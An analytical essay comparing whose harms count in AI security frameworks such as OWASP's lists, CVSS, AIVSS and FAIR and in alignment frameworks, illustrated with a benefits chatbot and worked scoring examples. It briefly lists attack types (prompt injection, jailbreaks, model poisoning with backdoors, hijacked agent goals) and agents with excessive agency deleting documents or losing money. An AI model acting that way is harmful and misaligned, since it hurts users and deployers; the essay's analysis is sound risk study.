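# Whose harms count in AI security frameworks and in alignment frameworks

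## What a harm model is and which frameworks are compared

Organizations that build or run AI systems manage the risks with published frameworks, such as ranked lists of weaknesses, scoring methods, codes of conduct for the model, and policies on dangerous capabilities. Every such framework contains a harm model, which sets out who can be harmed, in what ways, by what causes, and how the harms are weighed against each other. Frameworks from application security, which protects software against attackers, mostly score the harm a failure does to the organization that runs the software, while frameworks from AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, deal mostly with harm to users, bystanders and society. As a result, competent teams from the two fields can disagree about what to fix first in the same faulty system.

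### A benefits office's chatbot

Many offices that pay unemployment benefits have a website chatbot to answer claimants' questions. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, found such chatbots in 25 US states and asked each one three questions. Only 14 gave a helpful answer to "How do I file for unemployment insurance?", and only six dealt properly with a question about quitting a job for health reasons. When asked which documents a claimant needs, New Jersey's bot replied that the pandemic programmes had ended, which a worried reader could easily take to mean there was nothing left to claim. Five of the other bots ran on generative AI. They did better overall but made some odd mistakes. Florida's bot stated the state's earnings rule correctly, then told a hypothetical claimant that $7,000 did not meet a $4,500 threshold.

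When a bot like this fails, it can hurt several parties. The office might be harmed if someone uses the bot to extract confidential files or runs up its computing bill. The person asking might miss out on money by believing a wrong answer. Someone named in an answer could be harmed if, for example, a claimant asks about a former employer and the bot invents a fraud conviction. The public pays for benefits granted in error and may read false statements that a prankster got the bot to make in the office's name.

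### Harm, loss and risk

A harm is a setback to someone's interests, while a loss is a cost recorded in someone's accounts. The two often occur together, but they don't have to.

On June 12, 1974, a woman named Hansen asked Don Connelly, a field representative of the US Social Security Administration, whether she was eligible for a benefit for mothers. Connelly wrongly told her she was not, and she left without filing a written application. The following May she learned she was eligible, applied, and received 12 months of back payments, the most the statute allowed. She also wanted payments for the 12 months before the interview, which she would have received if she had applied that day. The Supreme Court refused in a 1981 decision, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 81-29c* (1981), because only a written application counted and Connelly's error did not excuse her from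 that rule. Hansen therefore lost a year of payments, and the agency kept the money.

The facts of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) are similar. A former civilian employee of the Navy asked how much he could earn without losing his disability annuity, got wrong advice orally and in writing, and lost six months of benefits. Ho and colleagues expect American courts to treat a government chatbot's mistakes the same way. They say a private company may fare worse, and point to a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer.

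Whether a harm becomes a loss therefore depends a good deal on the law, which can change. In 1989 Congress passed a remedy for people in Hansen's position, which the Social Security Administration (1994) put into its regulations. Under *Deemed filing date in a case of misinformation*, a person who failed to apply because of bad advice can get an earlier filing date, and with it the missing payments. But the advice must have come from "one of our employees" acting in an official capacity, and the claimant needs evidence beyond their own word. The rule contains nothing about chatbots, so it is unclear whether a chatbot's wrong answer would count as an employee's. The agency might therefore owe payments when a clerk gives wrong advice but not when a chatbot gives the same advice.

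Even where the law does make the office pay, it may pay late and only in part. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used an automated system to accuse about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and later analysis found that 93% of the system's fraud findings were wrong. Ho and colleagues recount that nearly a decade of litigation led to a $20 million settlement, shared among just over 8,000 claimants.

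Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm", and most of the field uses something close to that. The definition leaves open whose harm goes into the calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the office's bot answers 100,000 eligibility questions a year and wrongly turns away one eligible person per thousand, each of whom loses $4,000. Expected harm to claimants is

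100,000 × 0.001 × $4,000 = $400,000 a year.

If none of them can recover the money, the expected loss to the office is zero. Both figures use the same error rate, but they differ because one measures severity to the claimant and the other measures severity to the office.

### The four questions and the parties

The bearer of a harm is the person, group or organization that suffers it. Five kinds of bearer come up repeatedly, and a government chatbot illustrates them. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes an assistant that answers the British public's questions about tax, benefits and visas. The developer, which trained the underlying model, is Anthropic. The deployer, which uses the model in its own service, is the Government Digital Service. The user is whoever types the question. A third party is someone affected who neither runs the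 system nor uses it, such as an ex-partner whose address appears in an answer. Society is the bearer when the damage is spread too widely to identify particular victims, as when citizens stop trusting official advice.

For an example of a harm model with all four answers filled in, look at the form for reporting AI incidents that Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, drew up for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its list of affected stakeholders runs from consumers, children and workers to businesses, governments and the general public. It has seven types of harm:

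- physical
- psychological
- reputational
- economic or property
- environmental
- harm to the public interest or critical infrastructure
- violations of human or fundamental rights

The person reporting can choose a cause from options that include intentional misuse, human error and failure to act. Severity ranges from "hazard", where nothing has happened yet, to "disaster".

This harm model is about as broad as possible, but the form's field for who was affected is optional. Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory, including those for the type of harm, its severity and the AI system's part in it. The OECD's definition of an AI incident also places few limits on who bears the harm. It covers injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment, so damage to a deployer's own property would qualify, as would an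 injury to a stranger. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has a similar but shorter definition that covers physical injury, property loss, and harm to infrastructure and rights.

### What security and alignment set out to do

Application security aims to protect a system and its assets from attackers. The traditional goals are confidentiality (outsiders cannot read data they shouldn't), integrity (they cannot alter it) and availability (they cannot knock the system offline). *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) adds authenticity and non-repudiation (keeping records good enough that nobody can later deny what they did).

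Alignment aims to make an AI system's behaviour match human intentions and values, but it is less settled whose intentions and values those should be. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment relative to those of the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole, depending on context. A benefits chatbot that saves money by discouraging claims might suit an unscrupulous deployer but be badly misaligned with the people who talk to it.

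The comparison takes in these security frameworks:

- OWASP's lists, in which a non-profit foundation ranks the most serious weaknesses in web and AI applications, along with its method for rating risks.
- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an open industry standard for grading how severe a software flaw is.
- ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, kept by the American non-profit MITRE.
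- The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, which is voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI.

And these on the alignment side:

- Behaviour specifications such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which set out how a developer wants its models to act.
- Safety tests, in which researchers measure how readily a model produces harmful answers or carries out harmful tasks.
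- Frontier safety frameworks, in which developers of the most capable models say what they will do if a model becomes dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, together with laws on the same subject.

Some frameworks span both security and alignment. Ghosh and colleagues, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera AI, wrote theirs for businesses that deploy AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. They define harm as a realized negative impact on "users, systems, or third parties". A system has no interests of its own, so damage to it presumably matters because it hurts an owner or a user. They think CVSS works well for security vulnerabilities but is not enough for assessing harm to users, because a small flaw in one component can lead to an injury that the component's score didn't reflect.

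### Accident or attack

Most writers who separate safety from security do so by whether something went wrong by itself or someone made it go wrong. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) bases the distinction entirely on this, defining safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding intentional attacks.

They explain the difference between noise and an intelligent opponent with a message sent from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob recomputes it to check for changes. This works against noise but fails against Eve, who wants to alter the message and can compute a new checksum to match. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key Eve doesn't have. Because an intelligent opponent adapts to the defence and noise does not, there is good reason to treat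 the two problems separately when choosing tools.

Under this distinction, a chatbot's invented facts and biased answers are safety problems. Jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and prompt injection (slipping instructions into text that the model reads) are security problems. GOV.UK Chat has figures on both kinds of problem. People made 508 attempts to jailbreak it during its two pilots, and the Government Digital Service reports that its safeguards stopped every one. Its latest accuracy score was 90%, so about one answer in ten fell short, often because it covered only part of the question. On those numbers, the bot's ordinary mistakes were a greater risk to the public than attackers were.

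Lin and colleagues accept that each kind of failure can cause the other. A hijacked car can crash, and a model that relies on its input too readily is easier to hijack. But they object to using "safety" for everything, as the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report did. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues still call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Engineers faced the same problem well before modern AI. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) found that the meanings of "safety" and "security" varied considerably with context.

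*When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same* makes the same distinction for the OECD's incident reports. This undated post on the OECD.AI site, which gives its authors' views and not the organization's, treats security as the part of safety that deals with malicious actors. It uses the example of a facial recognition camera that fails to recognize some people as human. Investigators need to know whom it fails and how badly. If people have learned to disguise their faces to get past the camera, investigators also need to know how widely the method has spread and which other products share the weakness, and they may have to keep quiet until someone fixes it. The OECD form doesn't collect that information. The post proposes either adding security fields or flagging security incidents for a separate process.

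All of this is sensible, but it concerns how a harm came about, and a harm model also has to specify who was harmed. The incidents in that post show that the cause of a harm doesn't determine who suffers it. In one, image searches for "Jewish baby strollers" returned antisemitic pictures, allegedly because of a coordinated hate campaign. The campaign was an attack, but the perpetrators didn't need to steal anything from Google or take its service down. Apart from some embarrassment for the company, the harm fell on the public, especially Jewish people.

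In a hypothetical reverse case, the benefits office's bot gets stuck overnight and calls a paid service repeatedly until someone notices in the morning. No claimant is online and no data leaks, but the office gets a large bill, so the accident harms only the deployer. Ghosh and colleagues list endless loops and runaway resource use among the threats to availability, so a failure without an attacker can still be classed as a security problem.

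| | Mainly the deployer or owner is hurt | Mainly outsiders are hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Fraudulent prompts allegedly lead an AI trading agent to send 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet | A hate campaign allegedly fills image searches with antisemitic pictures |
| Accident | A chatbot loops overnight and runs up a bill | A traffic camera misreads a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and an unrelated person gets the fine |

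The standard definitions encourage people to confuse the two divisions. When Lin and colleagues define safety, they name the possible victims as individuals, environments and institutions. When they define security, they name properties of the system, and they list assets such as the model, its training data, the computing infrastructure and the intellectual property. They acknowledge that attacks hurt people. But a security team that took its harm model from the security definition alone would start by listing what its employer owns, and that list would leave out the claimant who got the wrong answer.

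## Losses to the organization in application security scoring

In security, an asset is anything an organization owns or holds that is worth protecting, such as the benefits office's claim files. The traditional goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability describe the condition an asset should be in.

Protecting an organization's assets often protects outsiders too, because much of what it holds is information about other people. If the claim files leak, the office loses control of an asset and the claimants lose some privacy. But if the bot wrongly tells an eligible woman not to apply, she loses $4,000 even though none of the three properties has failed, since every file is still secret, unaltered and online. Security teams normally use "integrity" to mean that data has not been changed without authorization, though the word could be stretched to cover the truth of the bot's answers.

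### The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology

OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology is a worksheet for deciding how urgently to fix a weakness in an application. A tester scores factors from 0 to 9, then averages the likelihood factors and the impact factors separately. An average below 3 is low, from 3 up to 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. The tester then looks up the two ratings in a grid.

Likelihood has eight factors. Four are about the attackers: how skilled they are, what they stand to gain, how much access they need, and how large their group is. The other four are about the weakness: how easy it is to find, how easy it is to exploit, how widely known it is, and how likely the organization is to notice an attack.

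OWASP scores impact in two ways. Technical impact covers loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability (being able to trace an action to the person who took it). Business impact covers financial damage, reputation damage, non-compliance and privacy violation. OWASP prefers the business factors when the tester knows enough to use them, because "the business risk is what justifies investment in fixing security problems".

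The financial scale has four steps: less than the cost of fixing the weakness (1), a minor effect on annual profit (3), a significant effect on annual profit (7), and bankruptcy (9). Each step compares the damage with the company's finances, so a failure that ruins a customer but costs the company nothing scores 1. The reputation scale runs from minimal damage to brand damage, and the non-compliance scale runs from a minor violation to a high-profile one. The privacy scale is the exception because it counts the people whose personal information could be exposed, from one person (3) to millions (9).

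Suppose, again with invented details, that the office's bot can open a claimant's file once the claimant has logged in. Someone finds that a cleverly worded request makes it open other people's files, and about 2,000 files are within reach. A tester might score the flaw like this:

| Factor | Judgement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' skill | Some technical skills | 3 |
| Motive | Possible reward | 4 |
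| Opportunity | Some access needed | 7 |
| Size of group | Anyone with a login | 6 |
| Ease of discovery | Easy | 7 |
| Ease of exploit | Easy | 5 |
| Awareness | Obvious | 6 |
| Detection | The system keeps logs but nobody reviews them | 8 |
| Financial damage | Minor effect on the year's budget | 3 |
| Reputation damage | Loss of goodwill | 5 |
| Non-compliance | Clear violation | 5 |
| Privacy violation | Thousands of people | 7 |

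The eight likelihood scores average 5.75 and the four business scores average 5. Both averages are medium, so the grid gives a medium rating overall. If the technical factors were used instead of the business ones, the same flaw would probably be rated low. Confidentiality would score 7, but the other three factors would score 1 each because the files are unaltered, the service is running and the attackers can be traced through their logins. The technical average would therefore be 2.5.

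Now suppose the flaw exposes only one file, belonging to a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband. Privacy drops to 3. If the office expects little cost or publicity, financial and reputation damage score 1 each, and a minor violation scores 2. The average is 1.75, so the flaw gets a low rating even though the leak could get her killed. The privacy scale counts how many people a leak exposes but doesn't measure how badly it hurts each of them.

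OWASP lets organizations add their own factors and gives the example of a military application that adds one for loss of human life. An office that cared about the woman in hiding could add a factor for harm to her, but it would have to come up with that on its own.

The bot's wrong answers about eligibility are even harder to score. There is no attacker whose skill or motive the tester could rate. Financial damage would score 1, because the office pays nothing to the people it turns away.

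### Systems and people in CVSS 4.0

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System grades the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains it. Version 4.0 has been official since November 1, 2023, according to Red Hat, which helps develop the standard. Vendors publish these scores for all their customers, so the basic score can't depend on any one customer's profits.

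Part of the CVSS score reflects how easy the flaw is to exploit, and the rest reflects the damage to two kinds of system. The vulnerable system is the one with the flaw, and a subsequent system is any other system harmed when someone exploits it. The scorer rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability separately for each kind of system, which makes six impact ratings. If an attacker gets the benefits bot to display code that runs in a claimant's browser, the bot is the vulnerable system and the browser is a subsequent system. Ownership doesn't affect the ratings, so damage to a claimant's laptop counts the same as damage to a laptop in the office's payroll department.

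In this respect CVSS is fairer to outsiders than the Risk Rating Methodology, but its basic ratings measure effects on machines and data. When a flaw exposes a whole database, the confidentiality rating is high whether the database holds shoe sizes or home addresses. An organization can adjust the score by rating how much it needs confidentiality, integrity and availability. The highest setting is for systems whose failure would be catastrophic for the organization or people associated with it, such as employees and customers. A claimant would presumably count as a customer, but a stranger whom the bot falsely accuses of fraud would not.

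Version 4.0 also has two ways to record physical danger, both called Safety. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* includes human safety in its definition of a subsequent system. The vendor can also fill in a supplemental Safety metric to warn customers, but FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists it among the metrics that do not affect the final score.

The other kind of Safety does affect the score. An organization that uses the software can choose this value when adjusting the subsequent-system ratings to its own circumstances. *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4*, from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, defines Safety as covering cases where a person "can be predictably injured" if someone exploits the flaw. CVSS sorts subsequent-system damage into three levels, and choosing Safety puts the flaw in the worst one.

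The Safety value works well for something like an infusion pump that an attacker could switch off. It works less well for the woman in hiding, whose danger comes from a leaked address, because it can be assigned to integrity and availability impacts but not to confidentiality impacts. The vendor could use the supplemental Safety metric for her case, but that would not change the score. Neither the value nor the metric covers the loss of six months of benefits.

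### What OWASP's AI scoring system adds

CVSS was designed for ordinary software, in which a given flaw has much the same effect each time, but the effect of a flaw in an AI agent depends on what the agent's owner allows it to do. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adjusts for this. Version 0.8, dated March 19, 2026, starts from CVSS 4.0 and adds factors such as how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use, according to *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, an online summary. The score again runs from 0 to 10. All else being equal, a flaw scores higher in an agent that can send payments by itself than in one that drafts letters for a clerk to check.

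An independent agent with many tools can do more damage to its owner and to everyone else, so these factors raise the score without separating the two kinds of harm. One metric in an early draft, "Ethical Implications", might have separated them. The security company Precize lists it among the additions in version 0.5, along with the sensitivity of the data and how critical the agent's decisions are. Huang's *Decoding the Future of AI Security* introduced the first draft as a complement to CVSS and emphasized autonomy, manipulation of an agent's goals and weaknesses in groups of agents.

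OWASP intends the scores to help organizations that deploy an agent decide whether to keep using it, limit its features or stop using it. AIVSS leaves it to those organizations to work out who would be hurt.

### The Top 10 for LLM Applications

Most teams encounter OWASP through its ranked lists, which are more general than its scoring methods. In its *Top 10 2017 Note About Risks* (2017), which concerns an earlier list for web applications, OWASP explained that it scored only technical impact because owners were "best equipped to judge the importance of your applications and data". Readers of such a list therefore have to supply at least part of the harm model themselves.

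The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on August 3, 2026. Respan (2026), a company that tests AI agents, summarizes all ten entries, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports the damage OWASP names for several of them. The last column of the table below is a judgement based on that damage.

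| Entry | Damage described | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Harmful or biased output, leaked data, unwanted actions | Deployer and users |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of personal, financial or company data, and trouble with regulators | People in the data, and the deployer |
| 3. Excessive agency | An agent with too much power deletes or changes documents | Owner of the documents, often the deployer |
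| 4. Supply chain | A model or add-on turns out to be something other than its publisher claimed | Deployer |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | Hidden backdoors, or loss of the model's safety behaviour | Deployer, and sometimes users |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | Large bills, outages, copied models | Deployer, and the developer of a copied model |
| 7. Misinformation | Bad decisions and actions based on false output | Whoever relies on the output |
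| 8. Hidden context exposure | Leaked instructions and secrets that help attackers | Deployer |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Searches that return another customer's documents | Deployer and its customers |
| 10. Improper output handling | Malicious code that runs in browsers or on servers | Users and the deployer |

Outsiders appear in most of the rows, usually because their data or devices are connected to the deployer's system. Misinformation is different because a false answer can harm someone even when the system is working properly.

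Even for misinformation, OWASP has tended to describe harm in terms of its effect on the company. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, the previous edition's entry, gives the main consequences as security breaches, reputational damage and legal liability. In one scenario, a company offers a medical chatbot that isn't accurate enough, and patients are harmed and sue successfully. The scenario illustrates that a company can be at risk of "reputational and financial damage" without an attacker. The entry also mentions the Air Canada case and lists disruption to operations and legal trouble among the results. It notes that the airline lost the case but doesn't mention the passenger's losses. OWASP's main web page for the list still showed the 2025 entries in November 2026, according to the security testing company DeepStrike (2026), so many readers will still see this version.

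For the 2026 entry, Infosecurity Magazine lists security incidents, financial loss and operational disruption as the possible results. Anyone could suffer financial loss, but the other two happen to organizations.

OWASP's LLM Top 10 treats the model as a component of an application. Its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published on December 9, 2025, applies when the model can use tools, remember things between sessions and initiate actions. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* lists hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges, poisoned memory and rogue agents among the agentic risks. Most of these describe an organization losing control of something it runs. An entry on exploiting people's trust in agents is closer to the user's interests, since it covers people whom an agent misleads into a harmful decision.

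### The vote and the incident record

OWASP ranked earlier editions of the LLM list by a vote among practitioners. For 2026 it also collected records of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project leaders gave the vote more weight so that one unrepresentative year of data would not overturn the practitioners' judgement.

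Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency ranked similarly in the practitioner vote and the incident record. The largest difference was for misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record. It ended up seventh, two places higher than in 2025. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but on incident counts alone it would have dropped out of the top ten.

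OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", because teams work hard to stop these attacks and few successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible, since the 508 failed attempts to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat, for example, would leave little trace in a record of things that went wrong. But a smaller threat would also produce a low count, and incident counts can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations. The classification may also lower the count. Prompt injection is a way of causing other failures, so someone sorting a leak caused by an injected instruction might reasonably file it under disclosure.

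What the misinformation result shows about outsiders depends on where the incidents came from, and accounts differ. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) mentions only public vulnerability databases. ReversingLabs, which interviewed the project's founder and co-chair, Steve Wilson, reports that the incidents came from vulnerability databases and an AI-harm database. Respan and Mend.io, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and Cyber Security News give the same account. Wilson's account settles the question because he helped lead the work.

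A vulnerability database lists flaws in products, such as a bug that lets an attacker run commands on a server. It would rarely include a chatbot's wrong answer about benefits. An AI-harm database collects cases in which an AI system hurt someone, whether or not the software had a patchable flaw. Much of the evidence about misinformation therefore probably came from the harm database, and many of those cases probably involved people outside the organization. If so, the practitioners gave a low rank to one of the most common ways these systems hurt outsiders.

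They may have had other reasons. Mend.io thinks security staff pay most attention to risks that involve an attacker, and misinformation often doesn't involve one. Invicti thinks they were still picturing chatbots whose mistakes stay on the screen, even though models now write code and trigger actions.

The rest of the ranking counts somewhat against Mend.io's explanation. Excessive agency covers damaging actions regardless of why the model misbehaved, and an agent stuck in a loop can cause unbounded consumption by itself. Practitioners took both seriously, and Mend.io itself credits their votes with moving unbounded consumption from tenth place to sixth. The deployer usually bears the loss in both cases. Practitioners seem willing to worry about accidents that are expensive for their employers, although two entries are weak evidence.

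The incident record is probably skewed too, because a passenger misled by an airline's chatbot is more likely to complain in public than a company is to disclose that it lost data to a prompt injection. Deployers' own losses may therefore be more common than the record shows. The record also doesn't measure how severe the incidents were, so Mend.io goes too far in reading it as evidence that "the most expensive failures" have no attacker.

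Even when commentators take the misinformation result as a warning, they often have the organization's losses in mind. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a security flaw that doesn't exist, and an on-call engineer wastes three hours looking for it. The engineer's employer loses that time. The claimant who believes a false answer about her benefits would be at least as good an example.

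### Where "mostly losses to the organization" is accurate

Three of the four business factors in the Risk Rating Methodology measure what happens to the company. The fourth measures how many people a leak affects, but not how badly. FAIR, a method that expresses security losses in money, takes this focus on the company further.

CVSS 4.0 mostly scores damage to computer systems, including systems that belong to outsiders, so it is somewhat unfair to describe it as scoring losses to the organization. Its weakness is that the score reflects harm to people only if the organization using the software adjusts it. The organization can adjust the score when a failure would be catastrophic for its employees or customers, but a stranger counts only if physical injury is predictable. AIVSS builds on CVSS and adds measures of how much an agent can do, so the same judgement applies to it.

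The Top 10 for LLM Applications doesn't score losses, but most of its entries describe problems for the deployer. The main exceptions are misinformation and the disclosure of personal data. The practitioners' vote still decides most of the order, but the influence of the harm database makes the 2026 edition less centred on the organization than earlier editions. The agentic list is about as centred on the organization as the LLM list, apart from its entry on misplaced trust. This focus can't be generalized to all security frameworks, since MITRE's ATLAS and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework both name harms to outsiders directly.

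## Outsiders' harm counted through its cost to the organization

In OWASP's scenario about an inaccurate medical chatbot, the patients' injuries become a risk to the company when the patients sue. This is derivative counting, which measures a harm to outsiders only by what it ends up costing the organization, while direct counting measures it by how much it harms the person who suffers it. Suppose a patient follows the chatbot's bad advice and loses $50,000 in wages. Direct counting puts the harm at $50,000 no matter what the company pays. Derivative counting puts it at $50,000 if she wins full damages, $5,000 if she settles for that amount, and zero if she never finds out the chatbot was wrong.

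### Secondary losses in FAIR

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is the clearest example of derivative counting, because it expresses risk in money and specifies whose money. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, the industry standard that defines FAIR's terms, says risk is "measured and managed from the perspective of the Primary Stakeholder", meaning whoever owns the asset or is accountable for it. Other people affected by the event, such as consumers whose personal data is stolen, are secondary stakeholders. According to the FAIR Institute's *Primary vs. Secondary Loss in FAIR™ Analysis*, the primary stakeholder for a public body is typically the agency that owns the asset, and its constituents may be secondary stakeholders. The claimants would therefore be secondary stakeholders in an analysis of the benefits office's bot.

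The Open Group's standard divides an organization's losses into two stages. The primary loss is what the event itself costs the organization, such as idle staff, repairs and replacement equipment. A secondary loss follows if outsiders react, for example when customers leave, regulators impose fines or victims sue. The Open Group gives the example of a payment processor that suffers a breach, after which criminals commit credit fraud against its customers. The fraud adds to the processor's loss only once the customers demand relief, and at that point the standard classes them as "threat agents", the same term it uses for hackers. The term is surprising for fraud victims but consistent, since hackers and customers can both cost the processor money.

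With averages in place of the ranges that FAIR analysts normally use, the expected yearly loss is the frequency of the event times the sum of the primary loss and the expected secondary loss. Take the flaw that exposes 2,000 claim files. Suppose it would cause a leak once every four years, each leak would cost the office $60,000 to clean up, and there is a 40% chance of a reaction that costs another $500,000. The office's expected loss is

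0.25 × ($60,000 + 0.4 × $500,000) = $65,000 a year.

This calculation leaves out the harm to the claimants. That harm could be $100,000 or $10 million, and the result would change only if the larger harm made a reaction more likely or more expensive.

The Open Group explains that outsiders can impose a cost on an organization only if they detect the event. If an employee uses customer records to commit identity theft, customers and regulators can't hurt the company "unless that theft is tied back to the organization". An unscrupulous manager might take this as a reason to keep quiet, but The Open Group also observes that companies generally lose less after a public breach if they admit it and compensate people fully.

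FAIR is meant to help managers make business decisions, and an organization needs to know what an event would cost it. The problem comes when managers also use that cost estimate to decide which flaws to fix.

### The pass-through share

Let D be the organization's direct loss and H the harm to outsiders, both in money. The pass-through share, r, is the fraction of outsiders' harm that returns to the organization as a cost, through claims, fines or lost custom. The organization counts

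D + rH,

while everyone together loses

D + H.

In FAIR's terms, rH is the expected secondary loss. It was $200,000 per leak in the example above, so if each of the 2,000 claimants suffered $600 of harm, r would be about 17%.

Compensation isn't included in the total because it moves a loss without adding to it. If a plumber floods a kitchen and does $2,000 of damage, the householder is $2,000 worse off. If the plumber then pays for the repairs, the loss moves from her to him, but the total is still $2,000. Fines work similarly, since the treasury gains what the company loses. Legal fees are an exception because a lawsuit uses up people's time, so D + H somewhat understates the total loss when the parties go to court over who pays.

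Suppose a company that sells washing machines has a support chatbot with two flaws. Flaw A lets an attacker corrupt the company's order records, which would cost an expected $400,000 to rebuild. Flaw B makes the bot recommend the wrong hose fitting, which leads 1,500 customers to flood their kitchens and causes each of them $2,000 in damage. Handling the complaints takes $20,000 of staff time, and the company also bears a cost equal to 5% of the customers' losses.

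| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Company's direct loss (D) | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Harm to outsiders (H) | $0 | $3,000,000 |
| What the company counts (D + rH) | $400,000 | $170,000 |
| What everyone loses (D + H) | $400,000 | $3,020,000 |

The company fixes A first, though B does more than seven times as much damage. This can happen even if everyone at the company cares about the customers and does the arithmetic correctly. B overtakes A only if 20,000 + 3,000,000r is greater than 400,000, which requires r to exceed about 12.7%. If customers' losses came back to the company only as compensation, more than 190 of the 1,500 customers would have to recover their losses in full.

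When the benefits office's bot turns away an eligible woman, her $4,000 stays in the benefit fund. If the office treats the fund as its own, D is −$4,000 and H is $4,000, so D + H is zero. That total describes the harm poorly, because the law meant her to have the money and she probably needed it more than the office did. Adding up dollars measures harm only roughly, especially when the victims are poor.

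### Who paid for cash-machine fraud

Researchers in the economics of security have studied what happens when the people who run a system don't bear the losses when it fails. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) compares how banks in different countries handled disputed cash-machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

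The spending figures fit poorly with the simplest version of the theory, which predicts that a bank will spend less on security if it can leave its customers with the losses. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), attribute the British result to moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the consequences. Bank staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they became lazy. Ignoring complaints presumably also meant that the banks missed evidence of flaws, such as a truthful report of a missing $200. The comparison covers only a few countries, which differed in other ways, and heavy fraud may itself have pushed up spending. But the comparison still suggests that a low pass-through share can make an organization worse at noticing problems as well as less willing to pay to fix them.

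Anderson credits another example to the economist Hal Varian. A computer owner might spend $100 on software to protect their own machine but is unlikely to spend even $1 to stop hackers from using it to attack Amazon. Anderson and Moore compare insecure machines to air pollution, since the owner bears only part of the damage. They also cite medical records systems, which hospital directors and insurers choose and buy, although patients lose their privacy if the system is bad. A chatbot's deployer is in much the same position as the hospital director. It picks the model and decides how much testing to pay for, but a wrong answer mostly hurts the person who asked.

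### Why so little of the harm comes back

Many victims never learn what caused their loss. A claimant who believes the bot's wrong answer goes without the money and has no reason to suspect that anyone owes her anything. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan use the term "disappearing defendant" for cases like this, in which nobody sues the person responsible.

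Even victims who know the cause may not think a claim is worth the trouble. If a bot costs 10,000 people $50 each, they lose $500,000 in total, but hardly any of them will hire a lawyer over $50. Group claims help, though often only partly. In the Michigan unemployment case, roughly a fifth of the people accused of fraud shared in the settlement.

Contract terms can also leave the loss with the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that clients who give an AI agent their login details will have to cover any money the agent loses. The bank has a reasonable case, since it didn't choose the agent, but it would bear almost none of those losses itself.

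Proving causation is particularly hard with AI. A patient who got worse after taking a chatbot's advice has to show that the advice was wrong, that the company is to blame for it, and that she would otherwise have recovered. The company has the logs, and the bot may give a good answer when her lawyer tries the same question.

A firm can't pay out more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined how this limit affects incentives. A firm with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because it loses everything in both cases. At most 30% of the harm from the larger accident becomes a cost to the firm, however good the courts are.

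In Shavell's model, x is what the firm spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and L is the size of the loss. The best level of care for everyone together is the one that minimizes

x + p(x)L.

Suppose the firm's assets, y, are smaller than L and the law makes it pay for every accident it causes. If it cares only about its average costs, it will minimize

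x + p(x)y

instead. Because y is smaller than L, the firm takes too little care, and if y is small enough it takes none. It may also do things it shouldn't do at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage.

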